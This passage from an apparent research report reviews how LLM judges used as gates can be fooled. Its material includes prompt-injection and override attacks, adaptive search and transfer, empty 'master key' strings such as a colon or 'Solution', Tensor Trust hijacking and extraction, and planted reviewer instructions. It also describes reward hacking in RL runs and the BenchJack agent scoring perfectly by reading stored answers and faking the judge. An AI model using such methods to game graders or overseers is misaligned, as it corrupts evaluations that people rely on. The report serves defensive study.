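Adaptive search starts with 50 candidate texts and submits each to the judge. It ranks them with a weight of 0.8 on success and 0.2 on similarity to the original text, which helps the attack look innocent. It then recombines the highest-ranked texts and alters the results by swapping synonyms, paraphrasing or inserting distractions. After 20 generations, the search has used 1,000 queries.

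Those queries added only about 7 points on the small model Gemma-3-4B, where a plain override that needed no search already succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with the headline 73.8% for the search. On Llama-3.2-3B, the search did slightly worse than the override. It helped more on GPT-4, where it added 13 points.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Maloyan counts an attack as successful if it changes the judge's score by at least two points or changes a pairwise verdict. The 2025 paper gives a margin of error of 4.9 points for the 73.8% figure, while the thesis gives 6.1 points for the same result, which matches the standard formula for 200 trials. A plain count out of 200 would also be a multiple of 0.5%, so the 73.8% probably reflects some weighting or exclusion. The thesis reports that attacks through the system prompt, where a judge's owner normally writes the instructions,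 worked considerably better than attacks through submitted content. A visitor to a gate can use only submitted content, and the table has no separate figures for those attacks.

### Transfer between judges

Transfer would let an attacker run 100,000 trials on an open model without any gate's owner noticing, then submit the finished text to a gate that uses a different model.

In an early study, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina et al. (2024) searched for short universal phrases that raise the score of any text they are added to. The phrases they found also worked on judges not used in the search, and could push scores to the maximum regardless of the text. Judges were much more vulnerable when scoring single answers than when comparing two.

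Maloyan also reports that attack texts optimised for one open model often worked on another. Between 50.5% and 62.6% of these attempts succeeded, only moderately below the success rates on the original models. The range doesn't cover commercial models, and he warns that attacks on open models may fail against them.

A larger comparison, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found much weaker transfer for some kinds of search. It introduced a testing system called RobustJudge and used it to study 15 attacks, including GCG and the method of Raina et al. In the main test, attacks that used a model's internals or searched its vocabulary transferred poorly to the four judges. A fixed text that combines several kinds of override and requires no search ranked first on every judge and every measure. Each search had a limited budget, so longer searches might do better,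 but the result suggests that ready-made texts are the better first choice for an attacker without the judge's weights.

The disagreement may come partly from the type of search. Maloyan's program altered readable sentences, while GCG picks tokens using one model's gradients. The resulting string may exploit quirks that other models lack, which would explain why an instruction in ordinary language transfers better between models.

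### How RobustJudge measured success

In the RobustJudge experiments, Li and colleagues paired reference answers with deliberately poor answers that they had checked by hand. In absolute scoring, the judge rated the poor answer from 1 to 10, with and without an attack. In pairwise comparison, it chose between the poor answer and the reference. On translation tasks, the combined override succeeded in 94.55% of scoring trials and 51.06% of pairwise trials.

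The 94.55% does not mean that the judge gave nearly every poor translation a high mark. Li and colleagues wanted to separate manipulation from real improvement, so they calculated

adjusted change = 0.1 × (change in score) − (change in measured quality)

and counted any positive result as a success. They measured quality by automatic comparison with the reference. Suppose a judge gives a bad translation 3 out of 10 both before and after an attack, while the injected text lowers its measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45. The score has not moved, but the adjusted change is +0.05 and the attack counts as successful. This is a reasonable way to detect a judge that fails to penalise damaged answers, but it says little about how many answers would pass.

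The pairwise figure is easier to interpret. In about half the trials, the judge failed to choose the reference over an answer that people had confirmed was poor. Some of these failures would have happened without an attack, since judges also make mistakes on their own.

Failure rates varied widely by task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the pairwise failure rate was 74.0% for code summaries and 69.6% for text summaries, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. This fits the idea that a judge is easier to fool when quality is partly a matter of taste. If so, a gate that requires a fact should be safer than one that requires an interpretation. But the choice of model could outweigh this advantage. In mathematics, the average failure rate was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

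### The effect of the judge's instructions

The wording of the grading instructions mattered just as much. Li and colleagues tested four open models with three widely used instruction templates. One is short and requires only a choice. The Google Vertex template adds grading criteria and requires an explanation. The Arena-Hard template does both and also requires the judge to write its own answer first. The table shows how often each judge failed to choose the reference translation when the attacker's text imitated the end of the task.

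| Judge | Short template | Google Vertex | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 49.2% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 73.3% | 0.0% |

Switching templates changed Mistral's failure rate by 59 points and Llama's by 73. Arena-Hard gave the best result for Llama and the worst for Mistral, although both judges faced the same translation task and attack. The owner of a gate therefore can't pick a safe model from a published table and assume its failure rate will stay the same under new grading rules. Even a small edit to the rules could justify testing again.

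### Newer models and repeated findings

Most of the published rates come from small or old models. JudgeDeceiver's two target models have about 7 billion parameters each, and the GCG study used models with 3 billion. Maloyan's 2026 thesis still uses GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for its results on commercial judges. The newest judges in any of these studies, GPT-5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, are from 2025 and appear in Li and colleagues' comparison of ten models.

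Results for those two newer models are mixed. Averaged over seven attacks, GPT-5 had a success rate of 82.8%, but the average adjusted change was only 0.118, or little more than one point out of ten. The quality correction could account for a good part of that change. For gpt-oss-120B, the averages were 92.1% and 0.256. One override, which tells the model to ignore the preceding context, succeeded against it 99.7% of the time with an adjusted change of 0.86, which is hard to reach unless the judge's own scores rise dramatically. Since gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, this also weakens the suggestion from Guo and colleagues' small test that reasoning protects a model against overrides.

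Progress on other tasks gives some reason to expect lower rates today. Anthropic reported that injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 as a tool-using agent. The rate for Claude 3 Opus as a judge was 42.9%. But the tasks and attackers differed, and an agent can ignore a suspicious passage and continue its work, while a judge has to assess the passage before returning a verdict.

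Researchers have reviewed this literature more often than they have repeated its experiments. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works on the security of LM judges and selected 45 for detailed study. They included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, which may have excluded recent work by newcomers. A survey can show that many groups have found weaknesses, but not whether another laboratory would get the same rate for a particular attack. Maloyan's thesis can't show this either, because it repeats figures from his earlier work.

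Separate groups have found that injected text can change the verdicts of many open models, and that judges are easier to manipulate when they score one answer than when they compare two. Raina et al. and Li et al. both report the second result, using different methods. The size of the effect is much less consistent across studies. Simple hand-written injections worked about 5% of the time on the two 3-billion-parameter models in the GCG study, but a plain override worked 60.1% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B, a model of the same size, in the four-attack comparison. The studies used different texts, grading instructions and definitions of success, so they don't provide a single rate for small models that can be applied to a gate.

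### Applying the results to a gate

A gate works more like absolute scoring than pairwise comparison, since the judge has no second reply to compare with the newcomer's. This makes the forum more exposed, because scoring is more vulnerable to injection. But a gate has a pass mark, and most of the scoring experiments count any sufficiently large rise in score as a success. If the forum's judge scored replies out of ten and required a 7, an injection that raised a wrong reply from 2 to 4 would count as successful under Maloyan's rule, but the attacker still wouldn't be admitted.

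The closest match in format is *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), which attacks judges that answer only yes or no. Such a judge assigns a score to each next token, and its verdict depends on the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No". The attack searches for short, natural-looking strings that reverse the sign of this gap. It draws candidates from the tokens that the judge scores highly at the start of its answer, so it doesn't need gradients. Its "ensemble" false-accept rate was above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, covering six Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges and four datasets.

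An ensemble rate presumably counts a wrong answer as accepted if any string in a set gets the judge to accept it, so the rate for a single string would be lower. The ensemble rate is more relevant at a gate with unlimited retries. However, the attacker needs the judge's next-token probabilities, which are easy to obtain for an open model, but a website would have no reason to show them to its visitors.

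Giving the judge a reference answer might also change the results. In RobustJudge's pairwise trials, the judge's input included the correct answer but didn't identify it as correct. A gate can label it, which should help against misleading context because the judge can compare the attacker's claims with an answer known to be correct. The label may help less against an override, which only instructs the judge what to output, without arguing that the attacker's answer is right.

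Li and colleagues showed how an attacker can use detailed scores as feedback. They tested PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud that returns five separate scores and an overall one. Neither ready-made attacks nor a search guided by the scores had much effect on the flawed answer they tried. They then added irrelevant filler to the search's answer. With 2,000 characters of input, the overall score reached about 8 out of 10, although the flaws were still there. With the more expensive version of the service, the overall score varied erratically, falling to about 1 at some lengths and rising to about 8 at others. This was a single example, and a gate with a 300-character limit would have prevented it, but without the scores the attackers could not have seen which lengths helped.

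A gate that returns only PASS or FAIL makes adaptive search harder. The search ranks candidates mainly by success, so if all 50 in the first generation fail, it can select only for similarity to the original text. The amount of protection depends on how weak the judge already is. If 5% of the starting texts work, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and the attacker can reuse the winner. If only one text in 1,000 works, the chance falls to about 5%. Hiding the scores is therefore most useful for a judge that already resists most injections.

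None of these studies combined a reference answer, a pass-or-fail verdict and an attacker who sees only the verdict, so *p* has not been measured for a gate like the forum's. The existing rates can still suggest when injection would be cheaper than solving the challenge honestly. At $0.001 per attempt, the 5% success rate for hand-written injections in the GCG study would be above the 2% break-even point for a challenge that costs $0.05 to solve honestly, but well below the 25% break-even point for the forum's easier question. At $0.0001 per attempt, it would be above the break-even point for both.

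A search would add little to the attacker's costs. A thousand queries at $0.001 each cost $1, while the owner would pay $4 to judge them at the prices used earlier. If the search produced a text that worked half the time, each later entry would cost $0.002. The search would pay for itself after 21 entries at the expensive challenge, but only after more than 500 at the forum. A limit on failed attempts would raise these numbers, unless the attacker could avoid it by changing addresses or by searching on a similar model run locally.

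## Experiments with empty answers that LM judges accept

An LM judge can also pass an answer that contains no instruction or argument. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that several widely used models accepted a lone colon as the solution to a mathematics problem, even though they were given the correct answer. The judges received a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to output YES or NO. The fiction forum's judge would work the same way, so these results apply to it more directly than most of the injection experiments do.

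### A training run that stopped answering

The researchers found the flaw by accident while training a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns to produce more like the ones that earn rewards. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference, and every YES earned a reward. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only the words "Thought Process:" and the rest with similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

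Nobody had designed an attack, but the training had worked much like the automated searches in the injection experiments.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw the same thing with a small judge they had fine-tuned to check mathematics. After about 450 rounds, the model in training began submitting a single "{" or long gibberish. Its rewards rose while GPT-4o's marks for the same answers fell. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at recognising correct answers in awkward formats, but it also accepted empty symbols more often (29.5% of the time, up from 23.6%).

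### Ten strings, five datasets

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses with no content, which they call "master keys". Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others are phrases that might open a solution, such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", including translations into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used each string as the whole response to every question in five datasets. One has 6,000 questions on many subjects, another has 5,000 open-ended reasoning questions, and three contain mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition level. None of the strings answers any question, so every YES is a false accept. The general-purpose judges had instructions to output NO if a response was unclear or incomplete.

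The table gives false-accept rates for some of the judges. "Average" is the mean over the ten strings, and "worst" is the highest rate for any one string.

| Judge | Multi-subject, average | Multi-subject, worst | All datasets, average | All datasets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
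| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 57.7% |

The average acceptance rate across strings can be badly misleading, because an attacker would use the string that works best. General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers, has an average rate under 10%, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the competition problems and "Solution" on only 0.1%. Rates also vary by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet rarely accepted empty answers on the multi-subject questions, but it accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a high-school dataset.

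The pass rate of the worst single string understates the risk if the attacker can try several. *AdvJudge-Zero* also tested these ten strings, and counted a judge as fooled on a question if it accepted any of them. By that measure, Qwen2.5-7B was fooled on 55% of the MATH questions. In the original study, the worst string for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH passed 31% of the time, and the average was 22%. The two studies probably used different grading prompts, so the counting method may explain only part of the gap.

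An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement, after correcting for chance). A forum owner who tested the model on a few dozen genuine replies, some right and some wrong, would reasonably conclude that it graded well.

### Judge size, reasoning and the question

Larger judges in the Qwen2.5 family were not safer. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-accept rate, but it hardly agreed with human graders. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

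Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the submitted response. They had noticed Claude 4 doing this in some cases. If the model solves the problem correctly, its solution matches the reference answer and it outputs YES.

If this hypothesis is right, a judge that can't see the question should wrongly accept fewer answers. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-accept rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 51.4% to 4.9% on the multi-subject questions. On the open-ended reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation can't be complete. Huang and colleagues tested the same model with a prompt that left out the question and also told the judge to reject nonsense, and it accepted empty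 symbols only 0.4% of the time.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five runs had mixed effects. On the multi-subject questions, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3%. On school arithmetic, it raised the rate from 87.6% to 95.5% for the same model and from 12.8% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The study tested reasoning and voting only in combination, so it can't separate their effects, but voting is a weak defence here because it can raise the false acceptance rate as well as lower it. A majority of five independent runs passes a string about 16% of the time if each run wrongly passes it 30% of the time, and about 99% of the time if each run passes it 90% of the time.

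Huang and colleagues recommend judges trained only to classify answers, without writing out reasoning. One such model, xVerify, accepted almost none of their strings. Its training probably explains this more than its output format does, since most of the judges in the table above also gave a bare YES or NO.

### Repaired judges and new strings

Zhao and colleagues propose a simple repair. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. A typical fragment contains only a statement that the solver needs to find the median. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on them all. The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, had average false-accept rates of 0.1% (7 billion parameters) and 0.8% (32 billion), with worst cases of 2.9% and 5.4%.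 They still graded real answers well, and the smaller one agreed with humans at a kappa of 0.90.

The ordinary examples seem to account for much of the improvement. An earlier 7-billion-parameter judge, trained on the 160,000 examples alone, had an average of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the fragments mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

None of the ten test strings was in the training data, so the repair generalised to some extent. But the test strings resemble one another, and there are many others. The same researchers searched 1.5 million short phrases for ones close in meaning to three of their strings, and tried six of the results on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half of the school arithmetic problems. It accepted "Solution:" for 36.6% of them, but "The solution" for only 7.6%. An owner could hardly predict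 such differences, and a blocklist would always be incomplete.

*AdvJudge-Zero* tested the repair more rigorously, using strings that its search had found on other models. The smaller Master-RM accepted almost none of the original ten strings, but it accepted at least one of the new ones on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset. That is still far below the 90% or more for most unrepaired judges, and the strings stopped working altogether when the experimenters attached them to a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone. The search had not targeted the Master-RM itself, so an attacker who did might have more success.

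The same paper also reports attempts at repair, with very uneven results. Fine-tuning on discovered strings cut Qwen3-30B's false-accept rate from 98.3% to 0.4% on strings from other model families. A new search against the repaired model produced 807 candidates, none of which worked. A similar procedure did not help Omni-Judge, a Llama-based grader, whose rate went from 30.4% to 32.3%. Giving equal weight to nine kinds of string lowered the rate to 10%. In another variant, Omni-Judge was trained on 50 strings, most of them of two kinds. It then accepted at least one unfamiliar string on 99.9% of questions, although it accepted strings from the same source as the training strings on fewer than 1%. A judge repaired this way therefore needs to be tested on strings from a different source.

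### Judges released in 2026

Some newer models rarely accept empty answers, while others still accept some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 strings on 471 mathematics problems, using the prompt without the question. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2%, but it accepted "{" on 84.7%. Its average rate over the 14 strings would be about 6%. Leaving out the question therefore does not reliably prevent judges from accepting empty answers, even for mathematics.

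The acceptance rate for a whole category of strings can also hide a much higher rate for a single string. Huang and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of responses made of empty symbols. Lyu and colleagues used the same problems and prompt and found that the model accepted "{" 69% of the time.

Their main experiment tested which flaw a model discovers first when it trains against a judge. A model has to produce a string by chance before the judge can reward it, and only 19 of 174,760 ordinary responses from their starting model fell into any of the 14 categories. They therefore planted the strings in the model's earlier training. In all 12 main runs where the model began exploiting a flaw, it started with the string that had the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The acceptance rate alone predicted the first string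 in only six of those runs. A person attacking a gate can copy a string from a published paper, so only the acceptance rate matters for that attack.

Neither this study nor *AdvJudge-Zero* tested commercial models, and the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 date from 2025. Some recent grading systems give no credit to the emptiest answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge, gives empty outputs a score of zero. It also reports that a second model found that only 3% of the rejected answers it reviewed might be correct, but an audit of rejected answers can't detect false accepts. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) runs an exact-match check first and calls the judge only if that fails and the program can extract an answer from the response. Rules like these would stop a blank reply, but whether they stop "Solution" depends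 on what the program counts as an answer.

### No command to filter out

A filter against prompt injection typically looks for commands, imitation system messages or verdict words, so it would miss an answer that is only a colon. *AdvJudge-Zero* measured how much filtering would help by discarding every string that contained a special symbol, a role label, a reference to the answer or a verdict word. The false-accept rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B, because that judge also accepted ordinary text. The word "Okay" followed by a comma passed on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset.

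Constant replies also won in an earlier study, but through prompt injection. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered "null models", programs that return the same reply to every question, in three chatbot rankings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each reply with another model's, the best null model won 86.5% of comparisons after the ranking's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the leading verified chatbot. Its reply was an elaborate text that imitated the structure of the judge's prompt and replaced the real comparison with a fake one. Constant replies that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the time, but the judge had a competent rival answer to prefer.

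### The forum's question

The open-ended reasoning questions are the most similar to the forum's question about its unreliable narrator. On these, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" 72.8% of the time and GPT-4o 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the string that fooled it most often 11.3% of the time. At $0.001 per attempt, cheating becomes cheaper than answering the forum's question honestly when 25% of attempts pass. At these rates, it would be cheaper against Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o but not Claude 4 Sonnet. At $0.0001 per attempt, it would be cheaper against all three.

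However, these are shares of questions, not of attempts. Zhao and colleagues ran the judges in this test at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, so the same string submitted for the same question should nearly always get the same verdict. If the forum keeps one fixed question, each string will work either almost every time or almost never, and the owners can test a few dozen strings before they open the gate to find out which ones work. If the forum draws from a pool of questions, an attacker can reload the page until a vulnerable one comes up.

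A five-word minimum would block nine of the ten strings, but not "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which has seven words. A minimum high enough to block that string would also reject an honest six-word answer that a newcomer might write, such as "he describes flames he slept through". The forum could leave the question out of the judge's input, since its reference answer makes sense alone, but doing so barely helped the larger Qwen model on open-ended questions. It also isn't possible when a question has no reference answer.

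## Recorded attacks and audits of working judges

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the attacks themselves or had a program search for them. There is less evidence about what people do when they have their own reasons to fool a language model. None of the well-documented cases involves a web gate. The closest is an online game in which players broke into each other's accounts by tricking a model into letting them past a password check.

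### Tensor Trust

*Tensor Trust* describes a game that Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) built to collect prompt injections written by people. Each player has an account of play money and protects it with opening instructions, a secret access code and closing instructions. An attacker, who can't see any of these, submits a text, which the game places between the two sets of instructions before sending everything to a language model. If the model replies "access granted", the attacker takes part of the balance. If not, the defender earns a small reward. Defenders can't tell the model to refuse everyone, because the game only accepts a defence if the model grants access when given the right code.

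This is very similar to a gate with an LM judge, where the access code is the reference answer. But the task is much easier than judging an explanation of an unreliable narrator, because it only requires comparing two strings, which an exact-match check does perfectly.

Players found two ways to gain access. A hijacking attack overrides the defender's instructions, so that the model grants access without the code. An extraction attack gets the model to reveal the code, which the attacker then enters as an honest user would.

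The first release of the data contained 126,808 attacks, of which 69,906 were distinct, and 46,457 defences. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a later release with 563,349 records from June 2023 to February 2024. Some records came from players testing their own defences. Of the 415,644 attacks on other players, 7.9% succeeded.

The methods changed quickly. Most players began by just asking for access or for the code. They then moved to a role-play that gave the model a new identity with a new password, and later to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the game's original model, could not repeat properly. Long blocks of repeated characters also became popular because they made the model treat the defender's opening instructions as unrelated text.

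Toyer and colleagues turned the data into two tests, with 775 hijacking attacks and 569 extraction attacks. They paired attacks with defences at random and kept only pairs in which the attack beat at least two of three reference models. This selection raises the success rate considerably. In the test, 81.6% of the hijacking attacks worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but few attacks succeeded in the game, where the same model guarded most of the accounts. The test therefore measures how well a model resists attacks that have already worked elsewhere. That is the right measure for an attacker who copies a proven injection, but it greatly overstates the danger from someone improvising a first attempt.

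GPT-4 did best, resisting 84.3% of the hijacking attacks and 69.1% of the extraction attacks, but it also refused 18.3% of the correct codes in the hijacking test. The smallest Llama 2 model resisted 66.1% of the hijacking attacks but accepted only 19.1% of correct codes. It often refused the defender's instructions as well as the attacker's. A gate's owner who tests a judge only with attacks could choose a model that rejects honest newcomers.

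### Scores of later models

Other researchers have since used the same attacks to test newer models. The 2025 results in the table come from *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025). The 2026 result comes from *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which used an untrained Llama model as a baseline.

| Model | Tested in | Hijacking resisted | Extraction resisted |
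|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| Claude 2.0 | 2023 | 53.1% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2025 | 40.0% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 44.8% | 52.4% |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 79.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct | 2026 | 25.8% | 16.7% |

OpenAI's models seem to have become much better at keeping the code secret between 2023 and 2025, but no better at resisting hijacking. More than half of the hijacking attacks succeeded against DeepSeek R1, even though it is a reasoning model. The scores for the leading labs' models stop at early 2025, so they are a poor guide to those labs' current models.

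Comparisons across years are also rough, because researchers don't all run the same test. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) found that the testing program used for ASIDE, a model design that rotates the embeddings of data, discarded 78% of the benchmark. The program had no place for a defender's closing instructions, so it dropped every case that had them. Measured extraction rates can also be too high, because a test that searches the model's reply for the access code can find a very short code inside an ordinary word. This adds roughly 18 percentage points to the measured rate for codes under five characters, but these make up only 6.8% of all codes, so the overall error is about one point.

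Models can also be asked to recognise these attacks instead of withstanding them. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), Clef-27B detected 99% of 75 extraction attempts and 93% of 75 hijacking attempts, with no false alarms on 150 harmless queries. Qwen3.5-4B, when reasoning step by step, detected only 47% and 64%. It repeatedly ran out of its reasoning budget, mostly on the attacks, although they weren't written to waste tokens. The same could happen to a judge with a token cap, which matters most if the gate lets answers through when the judge gives no verdict.

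### When the judge can leak the reference answer

Extraction is a risk for any gate whose judge receives the reference answer. The forum's judge has the sentence about the colour of the flames in its input, just as many players wrote the access code into their instructions. An attacker who extracts that sentence can reword it and submit it from any number of accounts. These submissions contain no injection for a filter to find and would also pass a more resistant model, so the owners could stop them only by changing the question.

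The danger of an extraction attack depends mainly on how much of the judge's output the newcomer sees. Tensor Trust showed attackers the model's whole reply. A gate that shows only PASS or FAIL reveals far less. An injection could still tell the judge to pass the reply only if the stored reference answer mentions, for instance, a fire, but each submission would reveal at most one yes or no. An attacker who can control the verdict that way could already get in, and would do this only to obtain a clean answer for later use.

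The risk of leaking the reference answer becomes serious if the owner shows rejected newcomers the judge's comments on what they got wrong. Toyer and colleagues saw Llama chat models give "helpful" refusals that accidentally revealed parts of the defender's instructions. Searching the comments for the reference answer would not catch every leak, because some models gave the defender's code away in a translation or as a riddle. When the researchers had GPT-4 look for such leaks, it found 84% of them. With an exact-match check, the stored answer never enters a model's input, so a model cannot leak it.

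### Reuse and repair

Tensor Trust showed each account's owner a history of the attacks on it, including the full text of each attack and the model's reply. The designers wanted players to repair their defences and expected them to copy good attacks as well. Chen and colleagues measured both. For each attack a player received, they picked about five others that were circulating among similar accounts at the time but never reached that player.

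When an attack beat a player's defence, the player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time. The rate was 0.7% for attacks that had failed and 0.03% for the comparison texts. Most of the copying happened within a day, and players who were already attacking others did nearly all of it. Players who were not yet attacking rarely started after seeing an attack. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six began with a text they had received.

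Attacks that players copied, meaning texts they had received before first using them, succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that players were the first to submit. Copied texts made up 8.9% of the attacks in this comparison but 23.2% of the successful hijacks. This supports the earlier cost calculation, in which an attacker pays once to find a good injection and then reuses it. Spammers wouldn't normally see a forum's log, but they can share working texts with each other, and moderators who publish the attacks they have caught may spread them further.

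The account's owner returned within a week after only 27% of the 12,531 recorded breaches. Of those who returned, 78% changed their defence, usually by rewriting the instructions. Similar attacks succeeded against these players 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards, while the attacks' success rate against other players stayed at about 25%.

Different breaches contributed to the before and after figures, so Chen and colleagues also made a stricter comparison. It used only the 203 breaches where similar attacks hit both the repaired account and other accounts, before and after the repair. The repair lowered the success rate by 24.5 percentage points relative to the other accounts, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 36. But across all the repaired accounts, the exact text that had caused the breach still worked 36% of the time, down from 86%. An owner who rewrites the grading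 rules after an attack should retry it before assuming it no longer works.

The records also show why the last step, in which ordinary code looks for a verdict, needs care. The game counts an attack as successful only if the model's whole reply is "access granted", ignoring capitals and surrounding punctuation. Among attack texts reaching a player for the first time, 13,839 succeeded. In another 9,621 cases, the reply began with the phrase but continued, for instance by offering further help, and the game refused access. Code that accepted any reply beginning with the phrase would have let in about 70% more of these attacks. The forum's code should likewise accept only a bare PASS.

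These players were motivated and inventive, which is an advantage over most laboratory studies, but they were competing for play money against models from 2023. The rules also asked them not to use bots, whereas a spammer would automate everything. It isn't clear how well their methods would work on other systems. Toyer and colleagues adapted three of the game's attacks to try to make three commercial chatbots tell a joke they normally refused to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text.

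### An audit of WebArena's judge

A working judge can have a flaw that nobody has yet exploited. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one that tested CAPTCHAs), looked for such flaws in ten benchmarks for AI agents. Their tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent read a benchmark's source code, check it for eight types of flaw, and write a program that gets the highest possible score without solving the tasks. It reported 219 flaws and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks.

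One of them was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks for web-browsing agents. Ordinary code scores many of the tasks. For others, an LM judge decides whether the agent's final answer means the same as the reference answer, or whether the agent correctly explained why it couldn't finish.

The error is in how the program builds the judge's input. It copies the agent's answer unchanged into a template of grading instructions, with no markers around the answer. An agent can therefore write an answer that looks like further grading instructions, and the judge receives it as part of the same text as the real ones. One verdict settles the whole task, so a single successful injection is enough to decide the result.

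This mistake is easy to make. People who work with language models made it in a well-known benchmark, so hastily built sign-up forms probably contain it too. The forum's gate would have the same flaw if its code only joined the pieces of the judge's input together.

However, the audit did not measure how often such an injection works. BenchJack's program beat all 812 tasks, mainly by using the agent's browser to open the files where WebArena stored the answers. In the tasks with an LM judge, the agent and the judge contacted their models through the same address, so BenchJack put a substitute program there that returned the favourable verdict itself. No real judge processed an injected answer in that run, so the perfect score is not an injection success rate. Wang and colleagues also rated flaws of this type as milder than most of the others they found, and they did not show that leading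 models use any of these exploits in normal runs.

The first repair limited the length of the answer and put labels around it in the judge's input, among other changes. BenchJack then got past 52 tasks by exploiting WebArena's ordinary code, without involving the judge. Its answer listed every whole number from 0 to 999 along with "yes", "no" and a few other common replies. The code accepted this answer because it only checked whether the right word or number appeared somewhere in the text. Within three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could no longer find a working exploit.

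Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that fixed scoring rules entirely remove the risk of prompt injection against the judge, but the rules still have to be strict. An exact-match check would have rejected the long list.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The best-documented attacks on judges in ordinary use come from academic publishing. Conferences and journals ask researchers to review each other's papers, and some reviewers have a chatbot do it, often against the rules. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI tools in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review). The instructions were in white or microscopic text, so that a person would miss them but a language model would process them with the rest of the paper.

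Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten only asked for a favourable review, three only told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined in detail which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven of the papers used the same wording, which suggests that authors were copying from each other, much as the Tensor Trust players did.

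Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that a separate count by the journal Nature also found 18 papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei had counted 14 institutions in eight countries, but it looked only at lead authors.

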